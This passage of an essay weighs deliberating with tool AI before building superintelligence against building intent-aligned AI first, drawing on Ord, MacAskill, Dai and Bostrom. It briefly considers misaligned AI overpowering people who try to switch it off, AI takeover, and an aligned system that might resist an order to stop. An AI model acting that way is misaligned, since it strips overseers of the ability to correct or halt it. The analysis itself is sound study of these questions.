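# Deliberating before building superintelligence: which choices waiting keeps open and which it closes

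## The choice between reflecting first and building first

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, and philosophers and AI researchers who think these companies may succeed disagree about what humanity should do first. Some think people should spend a long time, perhaps centuries or more, working out what they want from the distant future, using at most limited AI tools, and only then decide whether to build superintelligence. Others would first build advanced AI that does what its users intend, and then think through the same questions with its help.

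Both camps want humanity to reflect before it does anything it cannot undo, but they disagree about which acts those are. If building advanced AI is irreversible, then reflecting afterwards comes too late to decide whether to build it. Waiting also has losses, because people die in the meantime and a war or an engineered pandemic may come before humanity has decided anything.

### The terms

In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill defines superintelligence roughly as AI that would outdo the best humans across fields, from chemistry to negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human.

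Tool AI does bounded tasks on request and does not pursue goals of its own over long periods. A clear example is a program that predicts a protein's shape and then stops. *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 post by the physicist Max Tegmark against an AI race between the United States and China, uses the term more broadly, for AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He excludes AGI because, he argues, nobody yet knows how to control it, so solving the control problem would presumably make an AGI a tool by his definition. The narrower sense fits the debate about reflection better, because people who want to reflect with tools are trying to avoid building a powerful agent at all, even one they hope to control.

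Intent-aligned AI tries to do what its user or operator wants, whether or not that is wise. The definition comes from a 2018 post by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. In his example, an AI buys apples for its operator because it believes she likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. The AI has made a mistake, but it is aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted. An AI could also be intent-aligned with a dictator and help him entrench his rule.

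The long reflection is a proposed period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps such as spreading through the galaxy. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who developed the idea with MacAskill, would ideally give it thousands of years. He puts the upper bound at millions, after which delay starts to use up appreciable fractions of the future. In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, Ord describes the same messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has improved human morality over thousands of years, rather than a committee or a world parliament. He asks only that nobody cut it off.

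Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change some feature of society for a very long time. A constitution that AI systems enforce perfectly, with no procedure for amending it, would create such a state. A commenter in the same discussion suggests that earlier civilisations would have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to their husbands if they had been able to.

State risk is danger that builds up with each year spent in a given condition, such as the chance of nuclear war for as long as countries keep nuclear weapons. Step risk, also called transition risk, is danger met once in making a particular transition, however long it takes, such as switching on the first superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates both with a patient who has advanced heart disease. If he leaves it untreated, each day carries a small chance of death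 that adds up over the months. If he has bypass surgery, he runs a much larger risk once. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon lowers his step risk but adds to his state risk. The analogy fits individuals better than humanity, since every patient eventually dies of something and a species need not die on any such schedule. Bostrom accepts a limit of this kind by considering only the interests of people alive today and leaving future generations for later work.

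Option value, a term used throughout the debate, is the worth of keeping a choice available so that someone can make it later with more knowledge. For example, a traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket is buying option value.

### Where the long reflection came from

MacAskill was using the phrase "long reflection" by 2018. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, he described a time when the risk of extinction has fallen almost to zero and humanity, with far more technology and intelligence than it has now, puts off settling the stars to work out what is of value. The best-known version of the idea is in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which sets out a three-stage strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then holds the long reflection, and then sets about achieving its potential.

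Neither author made clear in these early statements whether the reflection comes before or after superintelligence. Existential security might come from an agreement not to build dangerous AI, or from an aligned superintelligence that guards against every other danger. "Far more intelligence" might mean superintelligent machines, or cleverer people with better tools. Dai went back to *The Precipice* and thought a reflection before superintelligence the more plausible reading, but found that the book "wasn't fully explicit". Ord replied that he had pictured the reflection coming first and thought MacAskill had too. MacAskill's 2026 essay does not settle the matter. He mentions the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, his name for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, but the essay is about what should come after superintelligence.

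### The two orders

On one reading, the tools-first order, people deliberate with only tool AI, then decide whether to build superintelligence. On the other, the aligned-AI-first order, they build intent-aligned advanced AI, then deliberate with its help.

| | Tools-first order | Aligned-AI-first order |
|---|---|---|
| What people build before they deliberate | Tool AI, such as theorem provers and protein predictors | Intent-aligned advanced AI, possibly including superintelligence |
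| Who deliberates | Humans, probably over many generations | Humans together with AI systems that can reason at or above their level |
| What help they have | Search, calculation, proof checking, simulation | Research, forecasts, advice and philosophical argument from the AI |
| What has to go right meanwhile | Every capable country and company refrains from building | The AI really is aligned, and nobody uses it to lock in their own rule |
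| Which decisions remain at the end | Whether to build superintelligence, of what kind, and everything that follows | How to use advanced AI and what future to aim for |

The dispute is about the last row of the table. People who favour the tools-first order think the choice of never building superintelligence remains open only in the left column. Their critics answer that people could stop an intent-aligned AI or ask it to help them keep that choice open.

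The table also makes the two orders look more separate than they need to be. People could build aligned AI of roughly human ability, deliberate with its help, and still hold off on building superintelligence. This would rule out a world without advanced AI. It might also rule out a world without superintelligence, if the last step is too hard to prevent once the earlier ones are public knowledge.

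There are already concrete proposals for building tools first. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) proposes that humanity close the gates to AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead. Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI under national safety standards, which he thinks each government would adopt out of self-interest, as governments did for drugs and aircraft. The United States and China would then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. Companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown that they could control it, and for the most dangerous systems the rules would cover development too. His plan includes the tools and the halt, but no long reflection. He speaks of waiting another couple of decades if necessary, far short of Ord's thousands of years.

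### Never, not yet, and build then decide

"Never build" means giving up superintelligence for good. "Not yet" means holding off until some condition is met. "Build, then decide" is the aligned-AI-first order turned into a policy, under which humanity builds superintelligence first and makes the large decisions about the future afterwards. "Never build" and "not yet" are easy to confuse because both mean a halt today, but under "not yet" the halt would end once the condition was met.

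Those who say "not yet" also disagree about what must happen first. Tegmark wants AGI to meet quantitative safety guarantees like those regulators already demand of other technologies, such as jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. Dai's condition concerns people. He argues that humans are themselves unsafe, and so cannot serve as builders or overseers of powerful AI, or as the standard to which it is aligned. Solving the control problem would therefore meet most of Tegmark's condition but hardly any of Dai's.

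A delay can also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom worries that this could happen to a moratorium presented as brief. He compares it to a swimmer who balks at cold water. When the launch date arrives, people say "not today", and they say it again at the next date. So the tools-first order keeps the option to build open only if the people living at the end of the reflection can still take it.

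The main participants in the debate disagree about whether to delay superintelligence and for how long. Ord would delay it until people are sure that the risk is low or unavoidable, or have found a low-risk version. Dai would delay it until humans correct failings such as poor philosophy and overconfidence in their own strategies, though he warns that the attempt may fail. MacAskill is closer to building first. He treats the transition as already beginning and asks what society should steer towards while it happens, but he leaves open how fast it should go. Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, opposes a long delay, arguing that people now alive would die waiting for medicine that advanced AI could bring. Eliezer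 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, demand a global ban on developing advanced AI.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on building eventually

Bostrom remarks in a footnote that Yudkowsky and Soares "seem to be in favor of eventually building superintelligence", after a presumably very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered supergeniuses. He reads them this way even though they propose a treaty of unlimited duration and the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that superintelligence should never be built.

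Their own writing mostly supports Bostrom's account. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, from the book's online supplement, they ask for a ban "for a long period of time" and describe the extra time it would give as ultimately finite. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the same supplement, they answer no, because they expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to make AI or that some rogue actor would get round the ban. They also think the ban should not last forever. They guess that holding humanity at its present level of competence would take draconian control of what people think and do, and they would consider it a poor choice even if it did not. They would use the time for biotechnology that makes future researchers far more intelligent, enough to have a chance of reaching superintelligence safely on the first try, so Bostrom's phrase about supergeniuses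 is unkind but roughly accurate.

They do not say outright in these pages that anyone should build superintelligent AI. They write about crossing from human intelligence to superintelligence and about "a world where smarter things exist", but the smarter things could be enhanced humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, is explicit. MIRI (2024) said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that humanity should build them only once it knows how to do so safely. MIRI's members need not share its position in every detail, but a footnote to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) reports the two men's own view. They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should instead enhance itself and let smarter humans work alignment out. It would be odd to want alignment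 worked out if nobody were ever to build the AI. The delay they have in mind is long. Yudkowsky, whom Dai quotes in the online discussion of the same update, no longer believes that civilisation as it stands would get to alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work.

So Bostrom's claim holds, although for Yudkowsky and Soares it is an inference, and their position counts as "not yet". Their version differs from the tools-first order in that they would hand the problem to people more intelligent than anyone now alive, whereas Ord would have humanity decide after it has had time to think. Dai is less hopeful about intelligence enhancement. He says the flaws he lists are mainly ones that look hard to fix even with it.

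## The argument that building aligned AI removes a choice

People who have deliberated with limited tools can still go on to build aligned AI, while people who have already built it may have no way back. The case for the tools-first order rests on this asymmetry. Ord and Dai each supply parts of the case, though neither writes it out step by step. In full, it has four premises:

1. "Never" may turn out to be the right answer to the question of whether to build superintelligence.
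2. Tool AI does not itself bring superintelligence about, so people who deliberate with it can still answer "never" when they finish.
3. Building intent-aligned advanced AI takes the step risk, spreads the know-how, shifts power and shapes the people who will deliberate, so that "never" is afterwards out of reach or much harder to carry out.
4. Reflection with the help of tools can teach people enough to change what they decide.

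If all four premises are true, the aligned-AI-first order gives up a choice that the tools-first order keeps. It would not follow that humanity should wait, because waiting also does harm and may close other options. The argument fails without the premise about learning, because keeping "never" available is worth something only if people might learn things in the meantime that bear on the decision. Similarly, a refundable ticket is worth nothing extra to a traveller if nothing she could learn before departure would make her stay at home.

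### Whether "never" could be right

Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence will be worth building can still accept that never building it might be right. Perhaps nobody can stay in charge of a machine far cleverer than humans while it goes on learning. The best possible result might then be humanity living as the pet of a kind owner, which people could reasonably refuse. Even an obedient superintelligence would give its operator enormous power, and people have tried for thousands of years to make powerful humans safe without finding out how.

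People might also gain many of the benefits expected from superintelligence without building a superintelligent AI, either by gradually becoming more intelligent or by running working copies of human brains on computers (whole brain emulation). On this view, it might never be wise to build a machine more capable than humans are at the time. Supporters of this route have to explain why enhanced humans would do better than the machines, and they usually answer that enhanced humans would start out with human values.

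Ord gives a related reason in his reply to Dai under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He put the long reflection before superintelligence partly because the risk of getting there "doesn't have to be borne". In an ideally managed world, he writes, people would instead develop lots of narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics software Mathematica. If such tools can supply most of the help people want while they think, running the step risk early gains them little. But this argument depends heavily on the world being ideally managed. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence regardless will not believe that it can decline the risk, even if humanity as a whole could.

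One reader in the same discussion asks how anyone will know when humans are safe. The exchange ends with the complaint that the answer seems to be "never", which makes the plan a non-starter. The complaint may be right about public support, though it does not show that "never" is the wrong answer. It does expose a gap in Dai's version of the plan, which includes no test for success. Without one, people five hundred years into the process could not tell whether to keep waiting or whether they had already learned that they should not build. Another reader hopes for a mathematical model of the tension between technology and political control, checked against history, that would show when society had become stable. That reader concedes that if nobody can construct such a model, nobody can know in any absolute sense whether humanity is safe.

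The premise does not depend on there being moral truths to discover. A commenter who rejects that idea describes morality as the rules that helped tribes survive, seen from the inside, and moral theories as rough compressions of a messy evolutionary process. The commenter still expects that people must answer some open questions before doing anything irreversible, though fewer than Dai does. Whether to build superintelligence would surely be one of them.

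### Whether tool AI leaves the question open

People could use an encyclopedia, a proof checker and an algebra program, which are Ord's examples, for a century without getting superintelligence as a by-product. Ord rejects the idea, which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, that a long reflection would ban all new technology until somebody proved it safe. He says neither he nor MacAskill has proposed that, and that the restrictions they have in mind apply to radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy.

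More useful tools are harder to classify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends that people start building AI fact-checkers, forecasters, policy advisers and tutors for politicians now, so that they are in wide use before AI speeds up everything else. It favors tools that improve as AI improves. This makes the tools attractive but complicates the tools-first order, because a forecasting program built on a general-purpose model gets better when somebody trains a better model. Demand for good forecasts then becomes demand for more capable general AI. The supply has been growing fast too. The paper estimates that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while the computation needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year.

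Users can also turn a tool into an agent. A language model that answers one question and stops is a tool in the narrow sense, but a user can run it in a loop and give it access to a computer.

One suggestion from the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction* is to hold AI capability at a fixed level. A society could announce that it will keep applying the models of a given year, say 2031, to medicine and manufacturing while it restricts the development of stronger ones. Another participant thinks this would give up less than it seems to, since new models arrive every few months, before people have explored more than a small part of what the old ones can do. This looks like the most defensible form of the premise. Tool AI leaves the question open if people hold its capability roughly constant and restrict research on its successors. If companies can keep improving their tools for the market,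 superintelligence could be close by the time deliberation ends, whatever the deliberators conclude.

### What building aligned AI changes

The four effects in the third premise play different roles in the argument. People run the step risk when they build the first system powerful enough to do great damage, before they can be sure that their alignment methods worked. If they survive and conclude on reflection that humanity should never have started, they will have run that risk unnecessarily, but having run it does not prevent them from stopping. Step risk is a strong reason to hold off, but it removes the choice only if the attempt goes wrong.

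After one project has aligned an advanced AI, other countries and companies know that it can be done and have some idea how, and they would still know this if the project deleted its system. Researchers also lose most of their bargaining power. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine learning researchers now have major influence through their choice of employer, and could refuse as a bloc to work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines. Once AI had automated their research, refusing to join a project would do almost nothing to obstruct it.

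Building aligned AI also shifts power, perhaps early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the risk of humans seizing power with AI's help arises before the risk of AI seizing it alone, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power. A group could entrench itself in a country or company using AI of only intermediate ability. The group would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance. A ruler in that position would have little reason to choose never to build superintelligence, and people who might prefer that choice would have no say.

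Advanced AI would also change the people who are supposed to deliberate. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe advisers that confirm whatever the user already thinks, and others that push the user to question it. They imagine that anyone could hire the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and lobbyists to argue for falsehoods. People might protect themselves by becoming stubborn, and so ignore good arguments along with bad ones. The argument can use these risks to support its premise, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive.

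A commenter on Dai's post describes a different mechanism, which would operate even if every AI system were honest. The commenter argues that moral progress comes largely from ideas passing through many people who have different blind spots and so notice each other's mistakes. If society hands much of its thinking to AI, a few very prolific and fairly similar AI systems will dominate that exchange. What people end up valuing also depends on the order in which they learn things. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order, and great intelligence does not obviously remove this effect. The tools-first order is also path-dependent, but it spreads the paths over many people and a long time. This advantage shrinks if the tools include fluent chatbots that everybody consults.

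### Whether reflection with tools can learn enough

Ord points to the progress humanity has made on these questions over the last three thousand years, often in difficult conditions, when the few people with the ability and freedom to think about them were disconnected from one another. He argues that the reflection should succeed if people remove the traps where it could get stuck and give it long enough. He also wants it to gather scientific knowledge about the limits of what humanity can achieve and the trade-offs along particular routes, especially routes with irreversible steps.

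Dai, who published his post on 24 July 2026, is less confident. He proposes the name Long Self-Correction to replace "AI pause", which leaves the length and purpose of the pause unspecified, and "long reflection", which he thinks implies that people have only lacked time to think. He lists eight human flaws. Four concern thinking. People have no moral theory free of serious problems, they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, they do not realise how bad they are, and they do not understand philosophy well enough to know how to get better at it. Two concern motives. In most places, he says, morality works as a status game that discourages careful philosophy, and the desire for power and standing drives a huge part of human behaviour, though almost nobody reasons about it openly when discussing the long-term future. People are also easy to manipulate through flattery, plausible arguments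 or hero worship. Finally, they fall for partial solutions because they do not see how closely the problems of human and AI safety are connected.

Dai's examples of partial solutions come from both orders. He thinks it over-optimistic to suppose that making AI aligned or obedient to humans, or to some favourite moral theory, would be enough to make it safe. His list also includes tool AI and "Scientist AI", a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict without acting on goals of its own. So Dai only partly supports the tools-first order. He agrees with its sequence, but he does not think the tools do much to fix the people who use them.

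In his reply, Ord treats the two proposals as parts of the same thing, with Dai's list showing what people would need to fix during a long reflection. He is very sympathetic but not fully persuaded, and says he is not sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. That is hard because it is unclear what standard humans fall short of. If the standard is an ideal reasoner, the claim is probably true but not very informative about whether another thousand years of reflection would help.

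Both men rely on the same past progress, which Dai calls mysterious. It is thin evidence, because there is only one human history and people judge its progress by the values it left them with. One of Dai's readers doesn't find the progress mysterious. In this reader's view, video rewards good behaviour by putting every public figure under scrutiny, and industrial wealth makes good behaviour affordable, since a rich person today can pay servants and has no use for slaves. The reader thinks the treatment of animals shows how little people's underlying values have changed. If that is right, technology and incentives produced the progress, and more centuries of thinking might not add much to it.

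Another reader objects that some things can be learned only by building, and compares pausing at this stage to studying a treehouse to learn how to build a steel skyscraper. The comparison works well for engineering questions. People with weak tools may never find out whether an alignment method would hold for a system far more capable than any they have tested. It works less well for questions about what people should want, since switching on a superintelligence would not show whether creating it was worthwhile. Tools could also help with research into enhancing human intelligence, which would teach people whether there is another route to the same benefits. The premise that people can learn what they need while waiting is therefore most plausible if they end up deciding never to build superintelligence or to take another route, and least plausible if they hope to prove that building it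 is safe.

Dai and Ord also disagree about when the process is safe. Ord would first deal with current dangers and build good defences against new ones, then reflect. Dai believes that humanity can secure itself only after it has largely corrected its flaws, because until then people might drift onto a wrong path they cannot leave, or end the process early out of collective overconfidence. If Dai is right, the tools-first order has a step risk of its own. Ord replies that he expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and that he is less worried about a bad start because he would not set up a formal structure. He admits that clearing all the traps before reflecting is a simplification.

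### Three senses of losing the choice

The claim that building aligned AI removes the choice of "never" could mean that nobody can physically undo the step, that nobody can enforce a decision not to build, or that nobody wants to make that decision any more. The strength of the argument depends heavily on which of these is meant.

**Nobody can undo it.** People who favour "never" presumably want a world that goes on without superintelligence. Building it is always irreversible in the trivial sense that humanity will always have built it, but that is presumably not their concern. People could physically switch off and delete an intent-aligned system of roughly human ability and live as they did before. They could not do so if a misaligned system overpowered anyone who tried to switch it off, or if self-directed probes were already on their way to other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest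 an international agreement that nobody send settling probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval, so that society can deliberate first. In this sense, then, intent-aligned AI does not remove the choice, but the attempt to build it has some probability of doing so, which depends on how likely alignment is to fail.

The argument is strongest in its claim that nobody could enforce a ban on superintelligence once aligned AI exists. By then know-how has spread, researchers can no longer block a project by refusing to work on it, and whoever is ahead has much more to lose from a halt. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how uncertainty about the winner helps agreements. The United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it, and could bind themselves in advance to share. Once one of them has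 superintelligence, it has no incentive to share. Similarly, two rivals who don't know which of them will win can each accept a ban as insurance against the other, but after one has won, accepting a ban would mean giving up power it already has.

Still, building aligned AI can't remove a choice that nobody can enforce today. The tools-first order already requires every capable country and company to refrain, and some people who agree that a long pause would be wise are certain that no pause of useful length will happen. Suppose that someone puts the chance of a lasting halt at 5% if humanity tries for one now. By that estimate, building aligned AI can lower the chance by at most five percentage points, however much know-how it spreads. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, it could lower it by up to 50 points. Much of the disagreement about the argument is about this probability, which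 philosophy can do little to estimate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that an industrial boom run by AI could give each person thousands of AI and robot assistants, if people chose to have them. A generation that grew up with these assistants and comparably advanced medicine would probably not vote to give them up. If some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, switching them off might also seem wrong. But if people know what they would be giving up and freely decide to keep it, they have still made a choice.

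The change of mind might have a worse cause. One participant in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares moral reflection to finding the prime factors of a very long number while someone supplies hints. The hints are true at first and correct real mistakes. Then the helper hypnotises the person into believing that the answer is two times two, and the person sincerely thanks him. The person cannot tell the hypnosis from the earlier hints, and outsiders might not be able to either if they have all had the same helper. Wishes could also be distorted without AI, since people who had lived for a thousand years without superintelligence might reject it out of habit. In this sense, the argument also needs the claim that AI distorts wishes more than time and custom do. The speed of AI and the small number of systems that everyone would consult make that plausible, but nobody has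 shown it.

### Telling aligned AI to stop

Critics of the argument reply that the operator of an intent-aligned AI may want it to stop. If people build such a system, reflect with its help and decide to go no further, they can tell it to shut down or to stop helping with research on stronger systems, and it will not resist. If the first aligned systems are no smarter than a capable human, people remain as free as before to never build superintelligence, and they have better advice when deciding.

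The reply is correct about the machine but leaves out the other people involved. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open who would hold the off switch. It might be a few company leaders, influential groups in a single country, or anyone if a developer publishes the model for free download. In the first two cases, a small number of people can choose "never", and everyone else has to hope that they want to. If the model is public, each user can stop their own copy but not anyone else's. The reply also assumes that the system is intent-aligned, which is hardest to confirm where it matters most, when the order to stop conflicts with something the system has been working towards.

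Developers could reduce the first problem by designing AI that refuses to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. That would protect the choice better than AI that simply obeys its users. But such an AI would no longer be purely intent-aligned, and the people who wrote its rules would decide in advance which of its users' wishes count.

### Using aligned AI to enforce a ban

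Critics can go further and claim that aligned AI would create a choice that humanity does not have today. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that all the major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody develops biological weapons, but that an agreement is very hard to verify and enforce. They think advanced AI could help. Monitoring technology could check compliance without exposing everything else it observes. AI negotiators could exchange two rivals' secrets, settle on a deal, and then forget everything except the deal. Developers could publish exact specifications of how their systems behave, and governments that could verify these specifications would know better how much of a threat a rival's AI posed.

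The same methods might enforce a ban on superintelligence. AI inspectors that could examine every large training run without leaking trade secrets would remove one of the main reasons governments and companies refuse inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban but do not expect one to last forever. If they are right that bans policed by humans eventually fail, and if AI can police better, then building aligned AI first might let humanity permanently avoid building superintelligence, whereas the tools-first order would only have postponed the ban's failure. This is the most damaging reply to the argument because it challenges the argument's strongest version, which concerns enforcement.

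Its weak point is timing. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would dramatically shorten this, since humans would still have to agree. The know-how would meanwhile spread as fast as software does. A ban would have the best chance if governments agreed on it before anyone built advanced AI and left only the inspection to machines. But then they would have decided first, as in the tools-first order.

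If narrow tools can detect a forbidden training run, people deliberating under the tools-first order can use them too and do not need advanced AI inspectors. If only advanced AI can detect one, a permanent ban on superintelligence requires a permanent force of very capable AI inspectors, and whoever controls them could use them for other purposes. Somebody who objects only to superintelligence might accept that risk, but if their main fear is concentrated power, the ban would replace one form of lock-in with another.

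### Letting AI reason about values

Another reply concerns the quality of the deliberation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI systems may support or even outperform humans on complex questions of philosophy, ethics and strategy, and says that officials already choose their advisers largely by personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideology. In an online discussion, a commenter outlined three positions that MacAskill might hold and asked him which, if any, was his. The third was a stronger version of this reply, in which people would hand the philosophical thinking over to AI altogether. On this view, AI should be compared with the people who would actually make the decisions, who fall far below the standard of an ideal long reflection, and today's Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already reasons about philosophy better than the US president or the general public.

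According to the same outline, if AI matched the best human philosophers on the problems philosophers now work on, there would be no special reason to expect it to go wrong more often than humans on new problems. It would also work far faster, and so make much more progress in the months that mattered. The commenter says people might disagree about whether a sufficiently advanced AI could perfectly simulate an ideal human deliberation. If it could, letting AI do the reflection would give a result at least as good as a reflection led by humans.

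The commenter agrees with Dai that a pause would be the best course, but asked him what he would do without one. Dai answered that good strategic advice from AI would help a lot, because humans are terrible at strategy, and that AI's competence in strategy might matter even more than its competence in philosophy. But he noted that somebody would have to establish that the advice is trustworthy, and then somebody would have to get leaders and the public to listen to advice they would not have thought to ask for. He also wonders whether AI systems might give quite different philosophical answers to different people, including their owners.

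The first reservation is harder to answer. People can learn to trust an AI forecaster by checking its forecasts against events. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this trust could carry over to more contested subjects, where nobody can easily check the answers. It might, but skill at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at deciding what to do with a galaxy. However, nobody can verify human reasoning about ethics either, so someone who rejects AI reasoning on that ground ought to be nearly as suspicious of three thousand years of human philosophy.

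Human reasoning may have the advantage that its mistakes have been recoverable. One of Dai's readers thinks that societies learn by trial and error, which works as long as errors stay small and slow enough for people to live through them. The reader would therefore concentrate on preventing steps that nobody can correct, such as an AI takeover, and expects this to be much easier than improving human nature. An AI that is right about ethics more often than any human could still be a more dangerous adviser than a human if people everywhere acted on its conclusions within a year.

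Even if AI reasons about values better than anyone alive, "never" may no longer be an option when it delivers its conclusions. It might conclude that humanity should not have built it. Better reasoning therefore answers the argument only if one of the other replies also holds, so that somebody can still act on the advice.

### Which decisions can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to a sceptic who thinks all work except alignment can wait. The sceptic argues that if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems. They agree that there is little point in some work now, such as searching by hand for new drugs that AI will soon find far faster. But they reject the argument for problems that arise before superintelligence can help, or where the opportunity to act closes early.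 They also think that early work can change when superintelligent help arrives, what it is like and who gets it.

The critics' examples of opportunities that close early include limits on concentrated power and rules for settling space. They don't include the choice never to build superintelligence, which seems to be the clearest case, since people will already have built it by the time an aligned superintelligence can give its opinion. Aligned AI of lower ability could still advise on the question in time, so the strength of the argument depends a good deal on which kind of AI the critics have in mind. The argument is very hard to answer if the plan is to go straight to superintelligence and reflect afterwards, but if the plan is to stop at roughly human ability and take stock, its strength depends on whether people could enforce the stop.

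They advise slowing the transition, but one of their suggestions, starting the rapid change earlier, conflicts directly with the tools-first order. If developers make the easy software improvements now, fewer remain for AI to find once it takes over the research, so the change spreads over more years and its fastest period becomes more manageable. Leaders would also have more time to benefit from good AI advice before they face the hardest decisions. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway may find this sensible, but for someone who wants to keep the option of never building it, an early start brings the world closer to superintelligence in order to make the final stage smoother.

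They are also pessimistic about how much time there would be for reflection afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while human thought and institutions would speed up far less. The paper compares this to living through the last hundred years with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, believed that if the American government had had only twenty-four hours to decide, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course. A plan to build first and reflect afterwards would place the reflection during this acceleration, so it would also need a halt, which people would have a better chance of agreeing on before they build.

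## Arguments that waiting closes options too

Deliberating before building superintelligence preserves the choice of never building it, but the world keeps changing in the meantime. Critics of a long wait have described six ways it could remove options. Some of the losses would be permanent, while others are delays or risks that a well-designed halt could reduce.

### People who die during the wait

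About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If he is right, people who die during a delay may lose centuries of life that nothing learned later can restore. This is the most certain of the six losses, because people will die during any delay, however well governments manage it. The number superintelligence would have saved is less certain.

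Humanity as a whole could still build superintelligence later, so the weight of these deaths depends on how much people now alive matter compared with future generations. In a paper two decades ago, Bostrom himself took the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might ever live. He concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Matthew Barnett objects that this conclusion depends on treating people now alive as replaceable and on assuming that a civilisation that waits will turn out as well as one that does not. He argues that if human values are so fragile that an AI may get them wrong, thousands of years of cultural change may distort them too. Although strong against a wait of ten thousand years, his objection is weak against a wait of ten.

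The best reply is that medicine can improve without superintelligence. If people using tool AI found treatments for ageing, fewer people would die during each further year of waiting. Bostrom agrees, and thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years, because they would be less likely to die in that time than in ten years at today's death rates. He doubts that mortality would fall quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials. One critic complains that he never estimates how likely such progress is over the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence, though how long to wait depends heavily on it.

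A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests a scientifically sound tradition of preserving people at the end of life, mainly so that young people would feel they had a stake in the distant future. If preservation worked, some deaths might not be final, but nobody has revived a preserved person.

The deaths also make a long wait harder to sustain. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker notes that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, and doubts that so many would sacrifice their own interests for distant descendants. He suggests that the project might be sustainable only if people lived much longer, so that most participants would see it end. But whether to extend human life that much is one of the questions they would be reflecting on.

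### A catastrophe before the decision

War, an engineered disease or the collapse of civilisation could come before people decide. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about one in thirty over the next century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 29% over a thousand years and 97% over ten thousand. Nobody has good reason to expect a constant risk for that long, but the calculation shows why Ord wants humanity to reach existential security before it starts a long reflection.

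Extinction would close every option for good. After a war or collapse that left survivors, people might rebuild and resume deliberating, though perhaps with worse institutions and less trust. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, adds that most dangers may be local. If so, a species that stays on one planet while it deliberates risks being wiped out by a disaster it could have survived by spreading to other star systems.

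AI that already exists also adds to the danger of waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which researchers learn things that make later steps safer, but the world stays exposed to existing systems. In the paper's scenario, a month's pause at the start of a rapid takeoff removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.12. A month's pause helps less the later it starts, and from about month 16 it does more harm than good. If developers move their research computing into safety work, they learn 2.16 times as fast, but this postpones the turning point by less than a month. The exact month depends on the assumed scenario and means little, but the pattern favours pausing early.

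Bostrom warns that if AI development is paused too soon, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help.

People who favour the tools-first order can reply that much of this danger comes from the AI they want to avoid building. Bostrom himself expects that if death rates change sharply around the arrival of AGI, they will more likely rise than fall, because near-AGI systems could spread bioweapons, run swarms of drones or help start a major war. A world that halts well before that point faces less danger while it waits. It would still face nuclear weapons and existing biotechnology, which tool AI might make safer or more dangerous.

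### The power that enforces the ban

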